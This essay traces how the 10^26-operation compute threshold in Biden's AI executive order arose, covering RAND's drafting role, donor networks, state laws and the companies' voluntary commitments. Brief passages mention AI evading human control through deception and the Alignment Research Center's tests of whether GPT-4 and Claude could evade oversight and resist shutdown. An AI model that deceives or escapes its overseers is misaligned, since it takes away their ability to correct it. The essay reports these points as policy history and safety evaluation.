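In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and other researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published a paper on "scaling laws". They trained many language models and measured how badly each predicted the next token, a quantity known as the loss. The loss fell in a regular way as compute increased:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. The improvement is small but predictable over a very wide range of compute. A developer could estimate what a larger run would achieve, and a government could guess who would have the best models from who had the most chips.

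Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this paper "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power mattered. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, gave him more evidence. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that summer, he argued that AI competition depended on data, algorithms and computing power, and that policymakers neglected the last. He called advanced computing "a powerful point of leverage between nations", according to the opening in CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*.

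When Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, his colleagues Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins shared this conviction. They spent that year and the next putting in place the October 2022 controls, which limited sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Officials justified the controls by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and Buchanan said the policy made sense whether or not one expected human-level AI.

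Jason Matheny's testimony to Congress is a closer forerunner of section 4.2 than the chip controls, which did not require American developers to report anything. Matheny had worked on technology at Biden's White House and now ran RAND, a research organisation that later helped draft the order. He testified to the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023, six days before the release of GPT-4 and two weeks before the date on the letter. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), recommended treating powerful AI hardware as critical infrastructure and considering requirements to track where it goes and "what it is being used for". It also recommended that the government require watermarking in AI systems that it bought or developed.

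In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to an armed services subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny (2023) said the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested requiring reports above 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters, respectively. Section 4.2 of the order, which Biden signed more than six months later, used the same legal power to require reports on the same activities.

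Other experts made similar proposals that summer. On 20 July CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, advised the government to track data centres that could efficiently produce frontier models. By then, White House staff could choose from several published plans for monitoring large training runs.

### Where the number came from

The order does not explain why it used 10^26, and White House officials do not seem to have explained it publicly since. Understanding AI called the number arbitrary. Earlier proposals suggest that the order's drafters had a reason for choosing roughly that level, even if nothing special happens to a model at exactly 10^26.

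Matheny's April figure of 10^27 was in bit operations, a smaller unit than the one the order used for its threshold of 10^26. The October 2022 chip rules multiplied a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. If Matheny counted the same way, and training used 16-bit numbers as it usually did, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. That is about three times the rumoured figure for GPT-4 and within a factor of two of the order's threshold. The unsigned memo also gives 10^27 and describes it as "just beyond the current frontier".

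The figure 10^26 appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July paper by 24 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that regulators should set safety standards for frontier models, receive reports on them, and perhaps license them. An appendix on legal definitions suggests that a rule could cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations, the usual kind in AI training). The advantages the paper gives are that such a rule would be simple and objective, and that a developer could tell beforehand whether a planned model was covered. The paper estimates that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more, so small companies and academics would be exempt.

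The paper tentatively suggested a threshold of 10^26 but said it had no definite recommendation. It favored a high threshold because no general model so far seemed to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, and nobody could predict when one would.

The order's clause on losing control also has almost the same wording as one of the paper's examples of a dangerous ability, "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Two groups are very unlikely to have arrived at this wording separately. Both lists include helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. These matches are better evidence of borrowing than any resemblance between the order and the pause letter.

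It is less certain whether the order took the figure from the paper or the paper took it from the order. The wording quoted here is from a revision of 7 November 2023, eight days after Biden signed the order, so the paper could have copied it. That seems unlikely, because the paper presents 10^26 as one possible example without mentioning that the president had just adopted it. One of the paper's 24 authors, Tantum Collins, is probably the Teddy Collins who had worked on the chip controls with Buchanan. The paper and the order may therefore have both drawn on the same conversations, rather than one drawing on the other.

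Jeff Alstott, who had worked at both the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND, gave Congress the same number six weeks before the signing. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 September that developers should have to guard against the theft of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He described this as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

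His remark is the closest thing to an explanation from someone with recent White House experience. It suggests the threshold was meant to exclude every existing model and include the next generation. Heim and Koessler interpret the order the same way and note that a regulator who picks 10^26 should believe that no current model is worryingly capable. A threshold above all existing models was also easier for companies to accept, though nobody has said this was a motive.

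Alstott proposed that independent assessors examine each frontier model before, during and after training, and that the government be able to hold back models the assessors judged unsafe. The order kept the threshold and also covered red-teaming, but it only required developers to report their results.

### The parallel with the pause letter

The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and the order's reporting duty began at about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. Both thresholds were just above the best model of the time, but anyone who worries about the next generation of models and is content to leave existing ones alone would choose a similar threshold. The memo, Alstott, and Anderljung and colleagues all did, and there is no visible sign that any of them took it from the letter.

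The letter's threshold also differs from the order's in that it depends on how powerful a system is and gives no figure for compute. A laboratory that spent 4 × 10^25 operations on a more powerful successor to GPT-4 would have broken the proposed pause while using less than half the compute set by the order's threshold.

The letter's request to track large pools of compute is a closer match, but Matheny had made nearly the same suggestion two weeks earlier. Buchanan and his colleagues on the White House staff also did not need the letter to understand why governments should care about large computers.

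It is harder to rule out that growing attention to AI influenced Matheny. On 8 March he asked senators to "consider" tracking hardware, and by 19 April he was recommending the Defense Production Act and specific numbers. GPT-4 and the letter both came out in those 42 days, and either could have encouraged him to go further. But he was also speaking to a different committee, one that oversees the armed forces. The Defense Production Act is a natural subject there, so he may have held both views all along.

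The unsigned memo gives a clearer hint. It argues that "ever more segments of society", including AI developers, now see the situation as untenable, and that many people are calling for government oversight. It doesn't mention the letter. But people who wanted section 4.2 or something stronger evidently found public alarm useful, and by late March the letter was a large part of that alarm.

The compute specialists and the campaigners also shared some background. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he worked on AI policy in Washington, and was among the people behind the chip controls. Concern about catastrophe therefore reached the White House years before the letter, through people who worked there. This makes it more likely that such concern influenced the reporting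 duty, but less likely that the concern came from the letter.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Many critics doubt that compute is a good guide to danger. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using it this way, according to ABC News. She called current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker is also one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, which notes that authorship did not mean endorsing all of it.

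Heim and Koessler concede much of this. More compute tends to mean a lower loss, a lower loss tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a correlation of 0.8 and that compute affects risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of what those models can do should generally determine which safeguards they need.

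This is a good defence of the order, which used the threshold mainly to collect information. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer had to write some reports. The investor Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if it took a model of 10^26 operations to "cure cancer". Under the order, a developer could have trained and released such a model after telling the government.

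The defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told ABC News that the measure was already starting to become obsolete in 2024. Improvements made after the main training run add to the problem, since estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest they can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model of GPT-4's size, at 2 × 10^25 operations, could then match an unimproved model trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26.

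Heim and Koessler reply that larger models benefit from the same improvements, so compute still indicates which models are the most advanced. That is true, but it matters less if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model exists.

The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold to keep up, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would reduce it automatically. But a lower threshold would bring in smaller companies and university groups, and regulators would have to supervise many harmless models to avoid missing some dangerous ones. Falling prices would also bring in these smaller developers. According to figures in Heim and Koessler, the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $70 million would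 cost about $7 million seven years later.

Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later adjustments usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. That advice is now outdated because developers have since put far more compute into later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results.

A developer could also evade the threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller ones, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The memo had already described the first method in spring 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the European Union's AI Act set up an independent technical way to check whether companies report their compute accurately.

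Heim and Koessler argue that cheating is partly self-defeating, since a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. They add that cloud companies can measure how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model. Distillation weakens the first argument, because it gives a small model abilities that were developed with someone else's compute. The order separately required owners to report large clusters, which would have helped a little, since officials could have asked the owner of a very large cluster why it had declared no training runs.

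*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" solution. The alternatives were worse for a rule that had to apply before a model existed, when officials couldn't test its abilities but its developer already knew roughly how much compute it would use.

### The threshold after the order

The European Union set a lower threshold than the executive order and imposed heavier duties. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Some models already in use exceeded that threshold.

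In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the order's reporting rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on their large training runs and clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. The department kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but raised the threshold for a cluster's networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

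California's legislature had meanwhile passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that borrowed the number. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

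A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which again uses a threshold of 10^26. Compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total, which addresses one weakness of a threshold based only on the main training run. Developers above the threshold must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

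Aguirre, the pause letter's organiser, supported SB 1047 and defended its threshold. He told ABC News that the number of operations was "by general consensus" the best available measure, though he accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what people wanted. His letter had contained no such number, so the campaigners seem to have followed the White House here. In 2026, the Trump administration issued a new order on frontier models but kept its benchmarks secret. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's joking bet that officials were hiding their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26.

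## Records of who helped to write the order

RAND, the research organisation that Jason Matheny has run since leaving Biden's White House in 2022, helped officials draft the order. Matheny told RAND's staff this a few days before Biden signed it. The drafts are not public, so it is much less clear which provisions RAND wrote or first suggested. The other evidence is press reports, a hostile senator's letter and some personnel files. It shows that people who had worried about catastrophic AI for years took part in the work, but not that anyone wrote a provision because of the pause letter or the extinction statement.

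### RAND's part in the drafting

The order does not name its authors. In the Federal Register text, Biden told agencies to consider the views of industry, academia, civil society and labour unions when carrying it out, but he did not say whose views had gone into it. In mid-December 2023, nearly seven weeks after the signing, Politico reported on RAND's part in writing the order. Its reporter, Brendan Bordelon, relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an unnamed AI researcher.

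The recording is the best evidence of RAND's role. Matheny was speaking to his own employees, before the article made the arrangement controversial. He may have exaggerated the importance of his staff's work, but he is unlikely to have made up their involvement, and RAND did not deny it afterwards.

Some of the other details Bordelon reported are harder to weigh. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarised Bordelon's report that RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had reportedly worked particularly on section 4, which contains the duty to report large training runs. The scientist was Jeff Alstott, who had given a Senate subcommittee the figure of 10^26 operations that September.

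Some retellings went further. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents". That is a stronger claim than saying RAND sent in written drafts, which White House staff could have rewritten completely.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson also described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz took this as an attempt to play down RAND's role, but it is a large admission, because whoever first recommends a provision usually has more influence over an order than whoever words it.

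The unnamed researcher made much the same point. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, quoted the researcher as saying that RAND had turned from technical assistance into an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions". RAND and its critic therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether a think tank should do it.

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center for research on biological threats and new technologies, thought the complaint was absurd. Giving analysis to policymakers "is literally what we do", he told VentureBeat in December 2023. He said neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it. He also pointed out that the voluntary commitments had already included the protection of model weights. That makes RAND a less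 likely source for the item, unless its staff had advised on the commitments too.

DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported in late December that the House science committee had written to express concern about RAND's possible influence on NIST, the agency the order had made responsible for working out how to test AI models.

### Cruz's letter and Alstott's six recommendations

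Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, asking RAND to explain its role "in detail", identify everyone there who had worked on the order and list its relevant federal grants within two weeks. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) adds that he wanted a list of meetings. The answers would clarify much about RAND's role, but Cruz was then the committee's senior minority member and could not compel RAND to give them.

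Cruz's letter takes its account of the drafting from Politico, apart from one comparison of his own, so it is not independent evidence of who helped to write the order. In that comparison, he wrote that the order "captures all six" policy recommendations in Alstott's testimony of 19 September 2023. The texts of the order and the testimony do not support this claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
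|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips; secure them; check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports, but at a much higher level; proposed checks on foreign customers; did not require security |
| Make developers protect frontier models from theft | Made them report what protection they had |
| Have independent assessors judge whether each frontier model threatens national security | Made developers report their own red-teaming results |
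| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Make gene synthesis companies check their customers' identities | Created a screening framework, binding only for federally funded research |
| Screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | Used the same framework, with no length in the order |

Five of the six have some counterpart in the order, but each counterpart is weaker or narrower than what Alstott wanted, sometimes by a wide margin. A cluster of Nvidia A100 chips could have been thirty times the size of Alstott's example without reaching the order's reporting threshold.

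The overlap is still too specific to dismiss. Gene synthesis is an unusual subject for an order on AI, and Alstott had raised it in testimony six weeks before the order, along with computing clusters and a threshold of 10^26 operations. But if he was already sending drafts to the White House by September, he may have been repeating what was in them, or what he knew officials would accept. The comparison supports the claim that RAND took part, which Matheny had already acknowledged, but it can't show who had the ideas first.

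Cruz's theory about the order's purpose is weaker than his evidence about RAND. He called section 4 a plan "to control speech" and cited RAND's earlier government contracts for disinformation research, but the reporting duty did not regulate what anybody could post or read. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, but the duty applied only above a threshold that probably no existing model had reached.

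### How Buchanan came to the White House

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published records about Matheny's earlier time in the White House. According to its article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022 and used them to bring in Ben Buchanan, later the special adviser on AI. Buchanan was then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded.

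Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The newspaper obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

These records are good evidence of how Buchanan got his job, but as the newspaper describes them, they do not cover the drafting of the order. Matheny left the White House five months before ChatGPT came out and sixteen months before Biden signed the order. The reimbursements mean that taxpayers, rather than Georgetown or its donors, ultimately paid for Buchanan's work.

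The headline's claim that a non-profit shaped policy is therefore an inference from where Buchanan had worked and who had funded his employer. The newspaper notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that he "answered only to" the president and his senior staff. He added that Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts. This is a good reply to the claim that a donor gave him instructions. It doesn't address the complaint that hiring from one think tank brings one outlook into government, because officials who already share that outlook don't need instructions to act on it.

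Matheny defended the practice in general before it became controversial. In Senate testimony on 8 March 2023, he recommended short-term and part-time federal appointments for leading AI experts from the private sector, because the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated there.

### The donor behind the think tanks

The complaints about RAND and CSET concern one donor, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of money and careers. According to VentureBeat, Politico called Matheny and Alstott "well-known effective altruists".

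An earlier Politico article from October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced many of the grants. These are the ones most relevant to the order and the warnings.

| Recipient | Grants | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 | Made the voluntary commitments; Sam Altman signed the extinction statement |
| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 | Matheny founded it and Buchanan worked there |
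| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | Places technology fellows in government and think tanks; Matheny sat on its board |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Published the extinction statement |
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023 for AI risks, $10 million in May for biosecurity | Helped to draft the order |

The donor also had ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on its board. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Moskovitz said any profit from his investment would go back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

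Matheny's connection to Anthropic is the most awkward for RAND. In September 2023, the month before the order was signed, he became one of five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of Anthropic's directors. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest, and that he had no financial stake as a trustee. But he had a formal role in governing one of the few companies that the reporting duty was likely to cover, while RAND was helping to draft that duty or was about to.

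Cruz overstated the financial links when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The group gave money to one of them and its main donor invested in the other, but neither company controlled it.

### The dispute over influence

Few officials know much about AI, so they ask outsiders for help. The most convincing criticism is that a donor that spends tens of millions of dollars on experts who worry about catastrophe has a large effect on who is available to help, even without bribery or secret orders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the process was "all kind of hidden". He feared that Congress would make one attempt to regulate AI, focus it on what he called "speculative science fiction", and then lose interest.

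Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that this focus would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing advanced AI would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since few others could meet the conditions.

RAND and Open Philanthropy rejected the charge. Hiday said RAND's "strict guidelines" stopped funders from influencing its analysis, and that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and so help smaller competitors.

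Donors can still choose whom to fund, even though RAND's guidelines may well stop them from changing a report's conclusions. Both RAND grants were for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which suggests that Open Philanthropy did not prescribe results and that it trusted him to share its priorities.

The order partly supports each side. Worries about catastrophe did not displace other concerns, since most of the order's requirements dealt with other subjects, including civil rights and work. Levine was right, at least in this case, about who would bear the burden, because the reporting duty did not apply to start-ups that worked with smaller models. But the section in which RAND was most involved contained one of the order's few direct demands on private companies.

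Raji's objection to licensing does not apply to the order, which required no licences, but people in the donor's network had wanted them. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group founded by the billionaire who started eBay. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said Alstott asked this because the document was not yet final.

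The unsigned memo that recommended licensing that spring may be the same document. It has the same subject and roughly the same date, and it includes the figure of 10^27 operations that Matheny gave a Senate subcommittee on the day of Alstott's email.

Section 4 includes neither licences nor independent assessors, though it probably would have included one or the other if Alstott and his colleagues had been able to write what they liked. White House officials either refused these measures or decided that they lacked the legal power to impose them. People in the network also disagreed about licensing. Matheny recommended it to Congress, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single agenda that served Anthropic.

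Nevo gave VentureBeat an innocent explanation for the many connections. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience had probably met them. If, purely for illustration, half of the specialists officials could have asked had such ties, two people picked only for their knowledge would both have them a quarter of the time. The ties of Matheny and Alstott are therefore weak evidence that anyone chose them for their beliefs. But Nevo's point doesn't fully answer Venkatasubramanian, who was complaining about how the pool of specialists came to include so many people with these ties.

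### Shared worries and the two warnings

Evidence that effective altruists influenced the order is easily mistaken for evidence that the warnings did. Specialists who feared the same dangers as the campaigners could have shaped section 4 even if neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement had been published. Open Philanthropy was already funding such specialists through CSET in 2019, and some of them had worked in the White House well before the pause letter.

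Specialists could also frighten politicians without a petition. In September 2023, Alstott told the subcommittee that without safeguards AI would eventually let one person start a pandemic that killed millions. The Republican senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Signatures would be some evidence of a direct link between the drafters and the campaigns. Of the people the critics name, Altman and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement, but they signed as company heads, and neither worked for RAND or the government. Cruz and the Washington Examiner looked for connections of every kind, and neither claims that Matheny, Alstott or Buchanan signed either warning. This is only weak evidence that the three men did not sign, because Cruz and the Examiner were mainly interested in money and jobs. A signature would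 not prove much anyway, since people who sign a letter usually held the opinion already.

The money provides a firmer link, but only to the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million about half a year before the center published the statement, and it also funded the think tank that helped with the order. A shared backer with consistent interests could explain any resemblance between the statement and the order, so such a resemblance is weaker evidence that the statement influenced the order. Neither Cruz nor the Washington Examiner traces Open Philanthropy's money to the Future of Life Institute, so it is unclear whether the pause letter had a similar connection.

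The warnings could still have helped the specialists. Public pressure to do something about AI might have led officials to ask RAND for existing proposals that they would otherwise have ignored, and a duty to report training runs may have seemed modest next to a demand to stop them. Alstott sent his licensing proposal four weeks after the date on the pause letter, which fits this account. But Matheny had asked senators to consider regulating AI before the letter, so Alstott may have been continuing the same work.

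The first message between RAND and the White House about the order would help show whether the pause letter influenced it. If RAND offered its ideas before 22 March 2023, the letter did not prompt the offer. If an official asked for them in April and mentioned the letter, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than anything now public.

### When the White House records will open

Such messages are probably in the National Archives, which took custody of the Biden administration's records on 20 January 2025. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the official papers of presidents and their staff public property but closes them to public requests for five years. According to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone may request Biden's and Vice President Harris's records from 20 January 2030, though the library may open some earlier. Under the same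 rule, the Trump Presidential Library began taking requests for records of his first term on 20 January 2026, according to its *Submit a FOIA Request*.

The drafts may stay closed for longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains that a president can restrict certain categories of records for up to twelve years, which for Biden would mean until January 2037. One category is confidential advice between a president and his advisers, which could cover many of the most useful papers. Former and sitting presidents can also claim a constitutional privilege at any time to keep a document closed. Requests also wait in a queue, and CBS News found that one to the George W. Bush library might take twelve years.

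Under the act, the archives can give closed records early to a sitting president who needs them for official business, a court that subpoenas them, or a congressional committee that subpoenas them and cannot get the information elsewhere. Cruz became chairman of the commerce committee in January 2025, which gave him a possible route to the papers that he lacked when he wrote to Matheny. If politicians release some of the papers this way, historians should ask what they left out.

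The five-year closure does not apply to departments such as Commerce, whose records come under a different law. Researchers can already request Commerce's correspondence about section 4, but departments may withhold internal drafts and advice. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover RAND's own files, because RAND is a private organisation.

A legal dispute over the Presidential Records Act has put the 2030 date in some doubt. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the whole act unconstitutional and said the president need not follow it. In May a federal judge ordered White House staff to comply with the act, but CBS News reported that the order did not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance.

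The government appealed. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reported that government lawyers would argue on 16 October that White House papers belong to Trump. The judges questioned that claim sharply, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. No ruling had been reported by early December. The case concerns Trump's papers, but if the courts strike down the whole act, the public could also lose its legal right to request Biden's.

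## How the companies shaped the voluntary commitments

The bargaining over the voluntary commitments is better documented publicly than the drafting of the order, because Microsoft and OpenAI published proposals during the bargaining. Both did so before the extinction statement came out. These proposals and the seven companies' existing practices account for most of what the companies promised in July.

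### From a one-month deadline to a joint text

According to Politico's profile of Bruce Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, the talks began at the meeting on 4 May, where officials told Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to come back in a month with ideas for regulating their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document listing what they might agree to. The White House chose the subject and the deadline, but it let the companies make the first offer, which gave them a lot of influence over the contents.

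Within three weeks of the White House's call for commitments, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (25 May 2023), which it presented as partly a response. The company promised to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to have experts from outside its product teams red-team high-risk systems before release. It also suggested an executive order requiring companies that sell critical AI systems to the government to attest that they follow the framework. This proposal was far narrower than the order Biden signed, but Microsoft made it publicly five days before the extinction statement, so officials did not need the statement to give them the idea of an executive order on AI.

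OpenAI had published its own plan on 22 May. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international agency that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute. As a first step, they wrote, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the requirements such an agency might one day impose. They did not mention the White House, but Altman had been there 18 days earlier and probably had the talks in mind.

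The White House also held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request, according to the fact sheet in AGORA. The pledge to protect model weights suited both sides. Companies wanted to keep valuable property, and Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that senior officials had warned that China might try to steal leading models.

Afterwards, the companies politely credited the White House with the work. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the pledges as "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", but Microsoft also thanks Biden for bringing the industry together to "hammer out concrete steps". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes the process as "coordinated by the White House".

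Microsoft's list of its own commitments, dated 19 July, is better evidence of who wrote the voluntary commitments. In one passage, Microsoft (2023) writes on behalf of itself, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, the four companies from the May meeting. They promise to work with the White House on a forum for safety standards and to report their progress to it at the end of 2023. The text that all seven companies endorsed doesn't include the end-of-year report. Microsoft and the other three also launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, five days after the White House announcement. The four had evidently agreed on some wording among themselves, and the seven companies' joint pledge to "establish or join a forum" probably came from them.

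Other people contributed too. Ben Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of public reports on new models, for example.

### Obama's part

Barack Obama joined the effort in June. The Blaze's *Biden enlisted Obama to help craft artificial intelligence strategy* summarises an NBC News report in which aides to Obama and Biden said the two men discussed AI by phone that month. Biden then asked Obama to work with the White House staff, and Obama kept in touch with Reed, Jeff Zients and Jake Sullivan. The aides said Obama had helped lay the groundwork for companies to let others test their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s AI approach* adds that he and Biden met for lunch later in June.

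Obama may well have made it easier for some executives to say yes. But outside testing was not his idea, since officials had already arranged a public test of the leading models by 4 May and Microsoft had made its offer on 25 May. By 9 June Zients was discussing the coming commitments in public. The story also comes from aides to two presidents, and it makes both presidents look good.

An Obama aide told Landers and Barr that Obama had pressed industry leaders on national security, bias and discrimination when he met with them. The aide did not mention extinction. If Obama was passing on a message from the White House, it was the one officials had been giving since early May.

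### What the companies already did or had offered

The table compares the eight pledges with what at least one company was doing, or had publicly offered, by the end of May 2023.

| Pledge | Earlier practice or offer |
|---|---|
| Red-team new models, partly with independent experts | Outside tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude; Microsoft's offer of 25 May |
| Share safety information and standards | Microsoft's offer to develop standards with other developers |
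| Protect unreleased model weights | A commercial reason to guard them |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Existing "bug bounty" schemes at some companies |
| Mark AI-made sound and pictures | Microsoft's marking tools for AI-made images, announced in May |
| Report what models can and cannot do | OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4; Microsoft's offer of an annual report |
| Research risks to society | Nearly 350 Microsoft staff working on responsible AI |
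| Use frontier models on problems such as cancer | Work that Microsoft was already advertising |

Each of the eight commitments was already practice at one or more of the companies, but they still had substance because one company's existing practice could be a burden for another. The text was also more demanding than the headings suggest. For example, it includes an insider threat programme and attention to five kinds of risk in red-teaming.

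One of the five items is the risk that a model might copy itself, and it is the closest the pledges come to addressing the fear of losing control. This item also had a precedent. As Microsoft described, the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that they were not yet capable enough. The center published its account on 18 March, four days before the date on the pause letter. People who worried about losing control of AI were already testing the companies' models, so they are a more likely source for this item than the letter.

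The companies had offered more in several places than the joint text contains. In its July list, Microsoft supported a new regulator that would license highly capable models and the data centres that train them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, and outside experts would help test each model at several points before release. Microsoft also promised to write a safety plan before it began training any highly capable model of its own. The October order imposed a duty to report training runs, which Microsoft, one of the companies likely to be affected, had already said it could accept.

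*Governing AI* also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, so that people could always switch it off. Microsoft introduced the idea by noting that "thoughtful individuals increasingly are asking" whether people can control AI as it grows more powerful. The paper appeared two months after the pause letter and may show its influence here, though Microsoft did not mention the letter and the joint pledges left out the brakes.

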